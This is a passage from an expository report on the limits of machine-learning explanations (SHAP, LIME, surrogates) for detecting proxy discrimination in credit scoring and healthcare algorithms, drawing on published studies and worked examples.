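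Comparing approval rates would expose the 46-point gap without any list. Interviewees for *The Fair Lending Model* said lenders make such comparisons for their riskiest models, mainly because regulators expect them to. That incentive is weaker now that the CFPB no longer uses disparate impact in supervision.

The twenty variables aren't necessarily unfair. Each may help to predict repayment, and Sharma notes that when creditworthiness differs between groups, a lender may need such combinations to predict it well. Someone still has to judge whether their predictive value justifies the gap, but a person who sees only the names of four variables won't know that this judgment is needed.

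### Longer lists and grouped lists

Even a complete list of variables would not make the proxy visible. In the example, a list would need 10 variables to cover half of the gap and 19 to cover nine tenths. A list of all 21 would show twenty variables with the same small weight, but not that the groups differ on all twenty in the same direction. If the list also gave each group's average for every variable, the reader would still have to multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results.

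Grouping variables saves the reader from having to add up their separate attributions. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the SHAP rule to whole groups of variables instead of single variables. They were responding to a related problem: when many variables depend on one another, SHAP divides their joint contribution into many small values that are hard to interpret. Grouping also reduces computation, by a factor of more than ten trillion when 50 variables are sorted into 5 groups. If the groups are independent and the model simply adds up their effects, a group's attribution equals the sum of its members' attributions.

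In the invented example, income moves the score by 0.48 on average and each small variable moves it by 0.08. Together, the twenty small variables move it by 0.49, so a list that grouped them would rank them about level with income.

A group total also accounts for effects that cancel. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) studies models that add up a separate curve for each variable. When two variables push the prediction in opposite directions, their importance as a group falls to zero as the correlation between them approaches one, even though each looks important by itself.

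The result depends on how the variables are grouped. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping them by meaning or by statistical dependence, and say there is no gold standard. Grouping by dependence would not help here, because the twenty variables are almost uncorrelated. If the bank instead sorted them by topic into five groups of four, a top-four list would name income and three of the groups, covering 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 26 per cent without grouping. But a label such as "account history" sounds like an ordinary business reason. Jullum and colleagues also acknowledge that grouping can hide a single variable that deserves attention.

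### When a few variables are enough

The case for short lists is much stronger when a proxy is concentrated in a few variables. Yeom and colleagues also examined a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had its eight inputs and its scores but not the model itself, so they fitted a linear model to imitate it, which explained about 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Using data on 290,085 people, they found only weak proxies for race, and gang membership accounted for much of these. When they exempted that variable, no remaining component had an association above 0.033. A short explanation that named gang membership would therefore have identified an important source of the proxies they found.

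Short explanations of this kind also take fewer queries to find. Karakaya and Ercetin treat each altered copy of an input that LIME or KernelSHAP runs through a model as a query that returns a limited amount of information. If only k of d variables matter, identifying them takes roughly k × log₂(d/k) bits. Measuring every variable's weight takes a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to d. For example, there are about 65 million ways to choose 4 variables out of 200, so identifying the right four takes 26 bits. Recording all 200 weights on a 16-level scale takes 800 bits, so it needs about thirty times as many queries if each query returns the same amount of information.

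Karakaya and Ercetin proved that this kind of limit sets the minimum number of queries any method needs to reliably find the right variables, and that an exhaustive search can come close to that minimum. In a simulation where 2 of 12 variables mattered, fitting with an L1 penalty needed more queries than exhaustive search but fewer than fitting without a penalty. When they added strong interactions between variables, both kinds of fitting kept making mistakes.

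The saving depends on the assumption that only k variables matter, which is false for the invented score. A method told to return four variables will still return four for this score, without indicating that the other seventeen also matter. Limiting the number of queries is not a good reason to stop at four here, because 22 well-chosen queries are enough to recover all 21 weights and the constant exactly if the model's output contains no noise.

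A short summary can also help a regulator control a complex model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) trained a credit model with 518 variables on a sample of about 300,000 people who had opened credit cards. They imagined a regulator who sees only a linear summary of the model in five variables, chosen with an L1 penalty, and requires the summary's weights to match set values.

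Without the constraint, the approval rate for non-minority applicants was 4.5 percentage points higher than for minority applicants. When the five variables were those that best predicted repayment, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When they were those that best predicted an applicant's group, the gap fell almost to zero, but the model's average squared error rose by about 10 per cent. The gap in average predicted repayment fell only from 10.1 points to 4.0.

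This is good evidence that five well-chosen variables can be enough to correct approval decisions. It does not show that a person reading the summary would notice the bias. Choosing the best five also required estimates of each borrower's race or ethnicity. The method works well only if a few variables capture most of the difference between the groups. In the invented score, the best four variables separate the groups with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.90 for all of them, so the regulator would have less control. Real credit files probably suit the method better, because many of their variables record the same debts and missed payments in different ways.

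## When two variables carry the same information, which one is named?

When variables overlap, a few of them can stand in for the rest, but the choice of which few to list becomes partly arbitrary. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses both annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Suppose a bank trains this model twice on the same data and changes only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The two versions can be about equally accurate but give the larger attribution to different variables. The bank's letter to a refused applicant would then give the reason as "insufficient income" with one version and "excessive debt-to-income ratio" with the other.

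When someone is looking for bias, the choice of which variable to name matters most if only one of the two looks suspicious. For example, postcode and income are often correlated, but a reader who may ask about race after seeing postcode in the explanation probably won't if it names income instead.

### How training favours one of the pair

The effect is easiest to see in lasso, which is linear regression with the L1 penalty described earlier. Suppose every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty λ is 0.10. Income has a correlation of 0.50 with repayment, and the debt ratio (scored so that higher is better) has a correlation of 0.45. The correlation between income and the debt ratio is 0.9. Lasso gives income a coefficient of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Income then accounts for 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 of the debt ratio's correlation with repayment. The remaining 0.09 is less than the penalty,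 so the debt ratio gets a coefficient of exactly zero. In another sample of applicants, the two correlations with repayment might be reversed, and lasso would then keep the debt ratio and drop income.

Caraker and colleagues treat lasso as always keeping exactly one variable from a correlated group, which is a simplification. If both variables had a correlation of 0.475 with repayment, lasso would keep both and give them equal coefficients.

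Gradient boosting, a common method for credit models, builds a long series of small decision trees and fits each one to the errors left by the trees before it. Suppose the first tree splits applicants by income. Much of what the debt ratio could have contributed is now gone, because income carried the same information. If the correlation between the two is ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variation in the debt ratio is new. In the simplified account that Caraker and colleagues give, later trees use the two variables in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ², and attributions follow the number of splits. The variable that came first therefore has an attribution

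1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as large as the other's. At ρ = 0.8 the ratio is 2.8. Out of 100 splits, about 74 would use income and 26 the debt ratio. Had the first tree happened to split on the debt ratio, the numbers would be reversed.

The formula exaggerates the effect at high correlations. Caraker and colleagues counted splits in models built with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, and found these ratios:

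| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees three levels deep | Trees six levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. Building a bigger model does not help. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the same three researchers found that a single model with about 15,000 trees gave less reproducible rankings than any other approach they tried, probably because a longer series of trees gives the variable that leads early more chances to extend its lead.

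A random forest also combines many trees, but it trains each one separately on its own random sample, so no variable gains a lasting advantage by coming first. As the number of trees grows, the ratio between the two variables' attributions approaches 1. For lasso the ratio is infinite, because one variable has no attribution. Caraker and colleagues derived these two results without testing them in experiments. Even when the ratio is close to 1, a tiny chance difference is enough to put either variable ahead.

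### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that a better way of calculating attributions would not solve the problem. Their theorem concerns three properties that people might want from a ranking of variables. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one variable above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is complete if it ranks every pair of variables without ties.

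The theorem also requires that, for any two variables in a correlated group, training can produce two nearly equally good models that rank the variables in opposite orders. This condition is called the Rashomon property.

The proof uses two models, A and B. Income has the larger attribution in A, and the debt ratio has the larger attribution in B. A complete ranking has to put one of the two variables first. If it puts income first and is stable, it also puts income first when it describes B, so it is not faithful to B. If it puts the debt ratio first, it is unfaithful to A for the same reason. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, and the researchers checked it with the program Lean.

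Two variables are exactly interchangeable when swapping them would leave every statistical pattern in the population unchanged. If a model gives two such variables different attributions, swapping their roles produces an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. A training method with no built-in preference between them will produce each order half the time.

Income and debt ratio are not exactly interchangeable, and few real pairs are. For such pairs Caraker and colleagues estimate how often retraining reverses the usual order as

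flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions over many retrained models, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is zero, the rate is 50 per cent. If Δ equals σ it is 16 per cent, and if Δ is twice σ it is 2 per cent. High correlation alone is therefore not enough. In data on breast tumours, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48 per cent of models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2 per cent.

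### How often rankings change in practice

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, each with a different seed, and ranked every model's variables by average SHAP value on a fixed set of up to 500 cases. They looked at every pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5, and counted a dataset as unstable if any such pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10 per cent of the models (at least 3 of the 20). They found 52 unstable datasets, or 68 per cent. The figure was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 variables and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

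The 68 per cent includes every dataset in which at least one pair of variables changes places, even if that pair ranks fortieth and forty-first. The paper's introduction wrongly presents it as the share of datasets in which the most important variable changes. Caraker and colleagues also call the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will miss many pairs whose true flip rate is near 10 per cent, but pairs with lower rates can also be counted by chance. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of being counted. In a dataset with 20 such pairs, if they varied independently, at least one would be counted about 79 per cent of the time.

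Studies that looked at the top of the ranking found more stability. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, again changing only the seed. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models. The lower end of the top four was less stable, and the amount paid in the latest month made the top four in only 78 models. One variable in the middle of the ranking took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found a similar pattern with 47 variables. The top-five lists from retrained tree models usually shared at least four variables, while the ranks of variables with almost no importance varied widely.

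Caraker and colleagues' own credit tests gave mixed results. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much. In artificial data built to resemble US credit files, income and debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped order of importance in only 8 per cent of models, far from the even split in the paper's opening example.

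In a simulation of refusal letters, the top reason given to 43 per cent of 6,602 refused applicants depended on which of 25 models produced it. Five of the eight variables were kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. A letter that cites salary instead of bonus is a nuisance for the applicant, but it would rarely conceal a proxy.

Rankings can change even when the seed has no effect. XGBoost gives identical models for every seed unless the user tells it to sample rows or variables at random. Caraker and colleagues turned that sampling off and trained on different portions of the data, and the rankings still changed. A lender that refits its model on new applications each year could therefore give different reasons even if it keeps the same seed.

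### When an audit becomes a coin flip

Caraker and colleagues apply the theorem to audits for proxy discrimination. Suppose a proxy for a protected attribute is correlated with a variable that is not a proxy, and the two are similarly important. An auditor trains one model, computes SHAP values and flags the proxy if it outranks the other variable. Under the corollary, the chance of a flag is about one half, so two auditors who each train their own model would disagree about half the time. If there are three protected attributes, each with its own unstable proxy, and the three results are independent, the chance of getting all three right would be about one in eight.

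The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The stated condition allows the gap in average attribution to be as large as σ, but at that size the formula gives a flip rate of 16 per cent. The flip rate is one half only when the two variables are equally important on average. The corollary also assumes a rather crude audit, which checks only whether postcode has a larger attribution than income. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcode would normally look at the size of its attribution. In the boosting example, the second-ranked variable still received 26 of 100 splits, and an auditor who saw the full table would notice it. It would be missing only if the model were a lasso that dropped it, or if somebody cut the list off between the two variables.

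That last case is the one that matters for sparse explanations. The order of the two variables hardly affects what a reader can suspect if both make a list of four, but if only one does, chance determines whether the reader sees the proxy. A lender that preferred to cite income could also retrain the model until income ranked above the proxy, and the accuracy figures would not reveal this.

The theorem covers the order of variables, but not whether the model uses the information they share. Suppose postcode lowers an applicant's score by 30 points and income by 10 in one model, and the numbers are reversed in another. Both models take off 40 points for the pair. Grouping variables by statistical dependence did not help with a proxy made of many unrelated weak variables, but it works well here because it puts the variables whose order is arbitrary in the same group. Caraker and colleagues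 recommend reporting a total for each correlated group, with a warning that the order inside it is unreliable.

### What a single deployed model still shows

A bank normally uses one model to decide whom to refuse, and that model's attributions can be ranked faithfully and completely. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the impossibility result concerns the set of models that training could have produced. An auditor who examines the bank's actual model, instead of training a new one, gets the same ranking every time if the calculation is exact.

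For many models, the variable that SHAP ranks first can change each time the explanation is run. Exact SHAP values are practical for tree models, but for neural networks analysts usually estimate them by comparing the applicant with a random sample of other people. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and repeated the estimate with different samples of 100 people. For a neural network trained on 45,000 loan records, two runs disagreed about the most important variable 43 per cent of the time. On two much smaller datasets, the same variable came first in about 96 per cent of runs.

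More computing reduces this kind of noise. When Caraker and colleagues repeated the estimate for one neural network trained on the tumour data, 11 per cent of pairs were unstable with samples of 50 cases and 4 per cent with samples of 200. Across retrained networks, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable, so in this case the choice of model mattered far more than noise in the estimate. Hwang and colleagues generally found that the choice of model mattered more on small datasets and noise in the estimate mattered more on large ones, and most credit datasets are large.

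### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy that gives up completeness. An analyst trains about 25 models with different seeds, computes each variable's average SHAP value in every model, and takes the mean of those values across the models. For each pair of variables, the analyst then divides the difference between the two means by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96.

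Suppose income has a mean attribution of 21 points and the debt ratio 20, and the difference between them varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 5. With 25 models, the standard error is 5/√25 = 1. The mean difference is then only one standard error, so the analyst reports a tie. This means that 25 models were too few to separate the two variables, not that their attributions are equal. The researchers' formula for the required number of models, 2.71 × σ²/Δ², gives 68 models to get this order right 95 per cent of the time.

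On artificial data, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate among correlated variables from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent. But the two tumour measurements still changed places 30 per cent of the time with 25 models, and stopped only with 50.

A tie clearly helps a reader looking for bias, because postcode and income both appear regardless of the seed. But the average describes what training tends to produce, and the bank used one particular model to refuse the applicant. If that model took off 30 points for postcode and 10 for income, while the average over 25 models is 20 for each, the tied report understates how much postcode counted against her. If the bank used a lasso that had dropped postcode, the report would name a variable that played no part in her refusal.

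Caraker and colleagues argue that a letter naming income and debt ratio as joint reasons would be stable, honest and compliant with US law. Its legal compliance is doubtful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the official comment on Regulation B requires the reasons for a credit-score refusal to "relate only to those factors actually scored". Averaging attributions over models the bank never used does not guarantee that. Caraker and colleagues suggest giving people who need to understand a deployed model that model's own attributions, with a warning about instability, next to the average. It seems better for refusal letters to give the deployed model's attributions with this warning too, and to keep the average for auditors who want to know what the bank's training process tends to favour.

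A bank could also remove the mismatch by scoring applicants with the average of all 25 models. The SHAP formula is additive, so a variable's attribution in the averaged score is exactly the average of its 25 attributions for that applicant, with plus and minus signs kept. The letter would then describe the model that made the decision, but the bank would have 25 models to validate and maintain instead of one.

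## Can an explanation match most decisions and still understate the disparity?

Attributions describe what moved a score. A surrogate also produces decisions, so a reader can run applicants through it and see how often it would approve each group. Its publisher usually reports its fidelity, the share of decisions on which it matches the model. Even with 95 per cent fidelity, a surrogate could in a bad case show no gap in approval rates between groups when the model's gap is 25 percentage points.

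### Fifty different decisions in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 800 from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one. The model approves 560 people (70 per cent) in the larger group and 90 (45 per cent) in the smaller one. A surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity gives 50 applicants a different decision from the model's. The gap between the surrogate's approval rates for the two groups depends on which group those 50 belong to and whether the surrogate approves or rejects them.

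| Where the surrogate differs from the model | Larger group approved | Smaller group approved | Gap shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the model itself) | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Approves 50 more of the smaller group | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Refuses 50 more of the smaller group | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Refuses 50 more of the larger group | 63.75% | 45% | 18.75 |
| Approves 40 more of the larger group and 10 more of the smaller | 75% | 50% | 25 |
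| Refuses 40 more of the larger group, approves 10 more of the smaller | 65% | 50% | 15 |

To get a general limit, let p be the smaller group's share of applicants, and let ε_S and ε_L be the shares of the smaller and larger groups on which surrogate and model disagree. The overall disagreement rate is

ε = p · ε_S + (1 − p) · ε_L

A disagreement raises a group's approval rate if the surrogate approves someone the model refused, and lowers it in the opposite case. Balagopalan and colleagues, in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that the error in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' average signed errors, in which opposite mistakes cancel. A group's signed error cannot be larger than its disagreement rate, so

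|gap shown − true gap| ≤ ε_S + ε_L ≤ ε / p

The last step holds because every disagreement lowers fidelity by the same amount, but one in the smaller group changes that group's approval rate more than one in the larger group would. In the example, one changed decision moves the smaller group's rate by half a point and the larger group's by an eighth of a point. In the worst case, every disagreement is in the smaller group, which gives 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The formula requires ε to be no larger than p, since otherwise the smaller group has too few members to hold all the disagreements. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants, even 99 per cent fidelity allows an error of 20 points.

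A surrogate can look fair on real data even when the model it explains is unfair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) report a surrogate that matched an income model on 90.8 per cent of cases but showed a gap between men and women of 5.8 points, when the model's own gap was 13 points.

### Why a short surrogate tends to follow the larger group

This can happen without anyone intending it, because a method that builds a surrogate to maximise overall fidelity adds whichever rule corrects the most decisions. Suppose it has room for one more rule. One candidate would correct 32 decisions in the larger group, or 4 per cent of that group, and another would correct 20 in the smaller group, or 10 per cent. The method picks the first, although the surrogate describes the smaller group's decisions less accurately. A penalty on length has the same effect. If each rule must raise fidelity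 by at least 1 percentage point to be included, a rule that helps only the larger group has to correct 1.25 per cent of that group's decisions, but one that helps only the smaller group has to correct 5 per cent.

*What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with LIME. A model gives a positive prediction to members of the larger group when a variable exceeds 5, but to members of the smaller group, 27 per cent of the population, only when it exceeds 6. LIME's linear approximation put the cut-off close to 5 for everyone. Most of its errors would then be for members of the smaller group with values between 5 and 6, whom the model rejects but the explanation shows as accepted. This matches the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated in the smaller group and all go in the same direction. If the groups were equal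 in size, the cut-off would be near 5.5 and wrong for both. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow decision tree might do better, because it could give each group its own branch.

### Fidelity gaps in four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such differences in surrogates they built in the ordinary way. They used income records for 48,842 adults, bar exam results for 20,427 law students, and records of whether 21,139 intensive care patients died and whether 6,150 defendants reoffended. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, withholding the protected attribute from both. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP, a sparse decision tree, and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable.

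The table gives their results for the neural networks, in percentage points. The fidelity gap is the difference between groups in how often the explanation matched the model. The signed error is how much the explanation misstated the gap between groups in average output. For the law students, both measures are averages over pairs drawn from five racial groups.

| Data (protected attribute) | Model's disparity gap | LIME: fidelity gap | LIME: signed error | Tree: fidelity gap | Tree: signed error |
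|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 16.1 | 20.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Bar exam (race) | 13.7 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Intensive care (sex) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending (race) | 21.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Some people got much worse explanations than others. Among the law students, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. The gaps were mostly smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear formulas suit it better.

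The signed errors are much less worrying. LIME matched the income model 20.6 points less often for one sex than for the other, but it misstated the gap in average predicted probability by less than 1 point because most of its errors cancelled. Its error on the gap in yes-or-no decisions could be larger. The largest signed error for ordinary surrogates in any of the tests was 4.9 points, far below the 25 points that the formula allows in the invented example. But a small error can matter when the true gap is also small. On the intensive care data, the tree's error of 1.9 points would be enough to nearly erase the model's 2.0-point gap or nearly double it.

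In the 16 tests of trees and additive models, fidelity was lowest for the smallest group 6 times, the largest group 7 times, and a middle-sized racial group 3 times. Size only partly determines how hard it is to imitate a model's predictions for a group. If a model predicts a low income for nearly every woman, a surrogate can match those predictions with very few rules, even if the data contain few women.

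### What happens when the explanation gets shorter

LIME used every variable in these tests, so its fidelity gaps cannot be due to leaving variables out. SHAP also used every variable and had no fidelity gap, because its attributions always add up exactly to the model's output. Balagopalan and colleagues then reduced the number of variables each explanation could use. On the intensive care data, the gaps for both LIME and SHAP grew as the explanations used fewer variables, and the income data showed a similar trend. Shorter decision trees sometimes had larger gaps too, but the pattern was irregular.

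This is the most direct evidence that brevity itself makes explanations fit different groups less equally. But the income results show that a large difference in fit can leave the disparity gap almost unchanged.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured sparsity without changing it. They compared six explanation methods on three datasets and treated sparsity as one of four qualities that might differ between groups. They found the clearest differences in sparsity and accuracy. One of their accuracy tests suits short lists of variables. They left the top k variables alone, added small random changes to all the others, and recorded how far the model's output moved. A large movement means the list omits something important. Differences between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear. If one group's explanations name more variables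 than another's, its members have more to read, but that does not by itself show that either set of explanations hides anything.

### Attempts to close the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues tried two ways of training better surrogates. For LIME, they fitted the linear formula once, found the altered copies it got wrong, and fitted it again with extra weight on those copies. This method doesn't require knowing anyone's group. It narrowed the gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets, but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. For decision trees, they repeated cases from smaller groups until every group was the same size. This did not help consistently, and for one model of the intensive care data it widened the gap substantially.

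They also tried changing the model being explained. When they trained the bar exam network to treat racial groups more equally, its disparity gap fell from 14 points to 9. The tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its AUC gap was 7.0 points, no better than before. On the intensive care data, they kept only ten variables that carried almost no information about sex. The fidelity gaps then fell to 0.6 points or less, but AUC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained. Both approaches require changing the model, so neither helps an outsider who has to explain one that a bank already uses.

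Dai and colleagues proposed in 2021 to add a term to LIME's formula that penalises any difference between the explanation's disparity and the model's. They reported promising results on one dataset. However, applying the penalty requires knowing the model's decisions for each group, and anyone who knows those could simply publish the true disparity.

It is uncertain how much fidelity gaps harm people in practice. In a simulation of law school admissions, Balagopalan and colleagues estimated that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants, about one in 300. They took the effect of good explanations from an experiment on beer reviews and assumed the effect of poor ones, so the figure is little more than an illustration.

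### Which data and models produce the gaps

Unequal group sizes are an obvious suspect, but a minor one in the simulations of Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They generated 20,000 artificial cases at a time, changed one property of the data, trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and explained them with LIME. They let LIME use every variable, so their results say nothing about sparsity. The largest fidelity gaps between the two groups were:

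| Property of the data | Largest fidelity gap |
|---|---|
| A variable predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |
| Training data lack part of one group's range | about 4.5 points |
| One group makes up as little as 5 per cent of training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks a variable that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

In the extreme version of the top row, higher values of a variable made the outcome more likely in one group and much less likely in the other. The 27.6-point gap arose in a neural network that did not receive the protected attribute, and the gap was 5.9 points when the network did receive it. The other two variables together largely reveal a person's group, so the network could probably still apply a different rule to each group, but only through a sharply bent function that LIME's straight line fits badly. If so, leaving out the protected attribute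 made the network use a proxy that LIME described poorly, in place of a difference it could describe fairly well.

Logistic regression had a gap of less than 1 point on the same data. It could not learn opposite rules for the two groups from these variables, so LIME could approximate it more easily. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity in both groups even when the model serves one of them badly.

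Results on real data partly contradicted the simulations. Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the tests on the income records, where working hours relate to income differently for men and women. Giving the neural network the protected attribute now increased the fidelity gap from 6.7 to 7.8 points. Leaving out nationality reduced the gap from 8.3 to 7.0, although omitting a relevant variable had increased it in the simulation. An auditor therefore can't reliably predict the gap from a description of the data and has to measure it.

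*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that the data also matter when language models write explanations in prose. The models described decisions about some groups less faithfully because certain variable values led to mistakes, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. The group label itself did not cause these mistakes.

### Gender gaps in explanations of language classifiers

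In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for similar differences in text classifiers. They applied six attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, which are small by current standards. Most of the test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words. They scored the explanations on seven measures. One was how far the model's confidence fell when they deleted the words marked as important in an explanation.

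In 72.4 per cent of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, the scores for male and female texts differed by more than chance would readily explain. In 54.8 per cent, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect.

Dhaini and colleagues included sparsity among their seven measures, but only as an outcome. They counted how many words received an attribution above a threshold. On defendants' records rewritten as text, this count differed significantly between men and women in 57 per cent of runs. They did not shorten explanations to see whether the differences grew.

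The differences persisted when they trained two models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentence pairs, and they concluded that the explanation methods themselves were partly responsible. The models may be a more likely cause. The task was to identify gender, and even with balanced data, a classifier with two options can learn to detect female words and answer "male" when there are none. An accurate explanation would then highlight a word in the female sentence of each pair and nothing in the male one. Different explanation methods also often favoured the same gender when applied to the same model, as one would expect if the differences came from the model.

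Training can reduce these differences. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports smaller gaps between groups after researchers trained a text classifier to suppress demographic information and match the reasons that people gave. But an explanation that agrees with people's reasons does not necessarily describe how the model made its decision.

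### Reporting fidelity for each group

Defenders of short surrogates can reply that the problem is reporting a single average. If the bank had said that its surrogate matched the model on every decision about the larger group but only 75 per cent of those about the smaller one, readers would have had reason to doubt the surrogate's finding of no gap. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend checking each group separately. This helps because, by the formula, the error in the gap can be no larger than the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. With 99 per cent fidelity in both groups, the surrogate's gap is within 2 points of the true one, however small the smaller group is.

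A surrogate can match the model equally often in both groups and still understate the gap between them. In the last two rows of the loan table, the surrogate matches the model on 95 per cent of decisions in each group, but it shows the true gap of 25 points in one case and a gap of 15 in the other. To reveal this error, the bank would also have to report how many people in each group the surrogate wrongly approved and how many it wrongly refused. Anyone with those counts could also calculate the model's own gap, so publishing that gap would be simpler. Fidelity per group is more useful for telling applicants how well the surrogate's rules describe decisions about people like them.

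Fidelity estimates are also imprecise for small groups. If a surrogate matches the model on 190 of 200 sampled applicants, its fidelity for that group is 95 per cent, give or take about 3 points. Combined groups, such as older Black women, have even fewer members, so Balagopalan and colleagues left them out. Most US lenders would also have to estimate who belongs to which group.

An inherently interpretable model avoids the fidelity gap because it serves as its own explanation. For other models, Popoola and Sheppard warn that equally good explanations for every group would not make the model fair. A surrogate that matched every decision in both groups would reproduce the difference between them exactly, but could still attribute the disparity to the wrong variable, as in Rudin's rearrest example.

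## Does naming the right variables show where the bias came from?

An explanation can leave variables out, choose arbitrarily between overlapping ones, or describe one group inaccurately. Even if it avoided these faults and gave the exact weight of every variable the model uses, it could still fail to show the source of a disparity, which may lie in the choice of what to predict or in how people produced the records the model learned from.

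### An algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

US hospitals and insurers run care programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use algorithms to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later health.

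The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

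The algorithm used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions matched later costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were.

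Predicting cost had some justification, since sicker patients cost more on average and the programme aimed partly to save money. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
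|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A list of the available variables would be the same for all three models, even though the Black share nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The share in the bottom row is still far below the simulation's 46.5 per cent, probably because the simulation compared patients on illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict. Those records don't exist yet when a model makes its prediction.

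Doctors could have corrected the scores, since they saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9 per cent.

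The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same variables and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### Why a complete explanation would miss the label

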